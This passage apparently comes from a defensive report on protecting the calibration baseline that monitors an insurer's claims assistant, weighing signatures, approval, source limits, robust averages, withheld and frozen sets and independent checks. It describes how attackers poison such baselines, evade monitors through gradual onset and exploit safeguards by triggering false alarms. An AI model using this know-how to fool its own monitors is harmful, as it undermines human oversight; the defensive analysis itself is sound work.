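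| Separate approval | Two people acting together; an approver who doesn't look | Advice only |
| Limits on one source's share | One source using many names | Proved for a simple average and tested on web requests |
| Robust averages | False cases that look ordinary | Tested on network traffic |
| Withheld cases | Anyone who can read or alter the hidden set | Tests show that tuning inflates scores on known cases; untested against an attacker |
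| A frozen copy beside the rolling one | Changes that began before the freeze | Tested, with partial recovery |
| Checks against independent data | A source that the attacker also controls; small changes | Tested on manipulated market data; only advice for baselines |

A digital signature reduces a file to a short code and locks that code with a secret key. If anyone changes a single label, the file no longer matches its signed code. The insurer should sign the cases, labels, thresholds and judge's instructions together, because genuine labels are no use if someone has replaced the thresholds. Whoever edits the files shouldn't hold the key. A signature shows only that nobody has changed the baseline since the insurer signed it, so it doesn't protect against a baseline that was wrong from the start.

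Requiring someone other than the operator, such as internal audit, to approve threshold changes guards against the operator's temptation to set loose limits. The request should show how many past alarms the new threshold would have suppressed, because the new value alone gives the approver little basis for a decision.

Limits on any one source's share of the baseline have the best theoretical support, but they work only if the insurer can recognise the source. A repair firm might submit claims under the names of 300 householders, so the insurer could count claims by bank account, repair firm and telephone number as well as by claimant. It could leave claims above the limit out of the baseline without refusing them. Kloft and Laskov warn that a limit on share isn't enough by itself, so they combine it with the limit on false alarms.

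They also suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough of it to estimate the false alarm rate. An insurer would need longer. Among 1,000 honest claims a week, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces about one alarm, and 0.5 per cent produces about five. Over four weeks, the totals would be about four and 20, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

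Robust averages, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues tested on network traffic, help with amounts of money. If 95 claims are for £2,000 each and five false ones are for £50,000 each, the mean is £4,400, but the median, or middle value, is still £2,000. Robust averages don't help with refusal rates, which matter most to claimants. Each refusal is recorded as 1 and every other outcome as 0, so there are no extreme values to discount. The median is 0 whether the assistant refuses 10 per cent of claims or 40 per cent.

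Withheld cases protect against insiders as well as tuning, because nobody can selectively alter the labels of cases they can't identify. If accuracy stays at 90 per cent on the known cases but falls to 75 per cent on a comparable withheld set, the insurer needs to investigate the known cases. The withheld set gradually loses its value as people see its results, so the insurer has to replace some of it each year.

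Keeping a frozen copy beside the rolling baseline only partly protects against slow changes. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that gradual onset during calibration cut a monitor's detection rate from 0.95 to 0.12, and that a frozen reference restored it only to 0.44. An insurer should therefore keep several frozen copies from different dates. If an attack began in March, a copy from January will still show the change even if one from May doesn't.

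Checks against independent data are the only defence in the table that can expose a baseline that was wrong from the start. Even a small check can expose extensive tampering. If someone has altered 20 of 200 labels, reviewers who judge 30 random files afresh have about a 97 per cent chance of reading at least one altered file. If someone has altered only three, the chance is about 39 per cent. Small changes can also escape an automatic comparison, as they did in the experiment with manipulated market data. Reviewing every file makes sense for labels with serious consequences, such as those on house-fire claims.

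Attackers can exploit some defences. Under Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, too many false alarms stop the baseline from updating. Someone who can cause false alarms could therefore keep the baseline out of date for months, and legitimate changes, such as a new exclusion, would then set off more false alarms. This is still safer than letting the updates continue, because staff will notice a stream of needless alarms, whereas a successfully poisoned baseline raises none. The insurer can limit the disruption by letting the person who approves revisions update the baseline by hand after reading the claims that set off the alarms.
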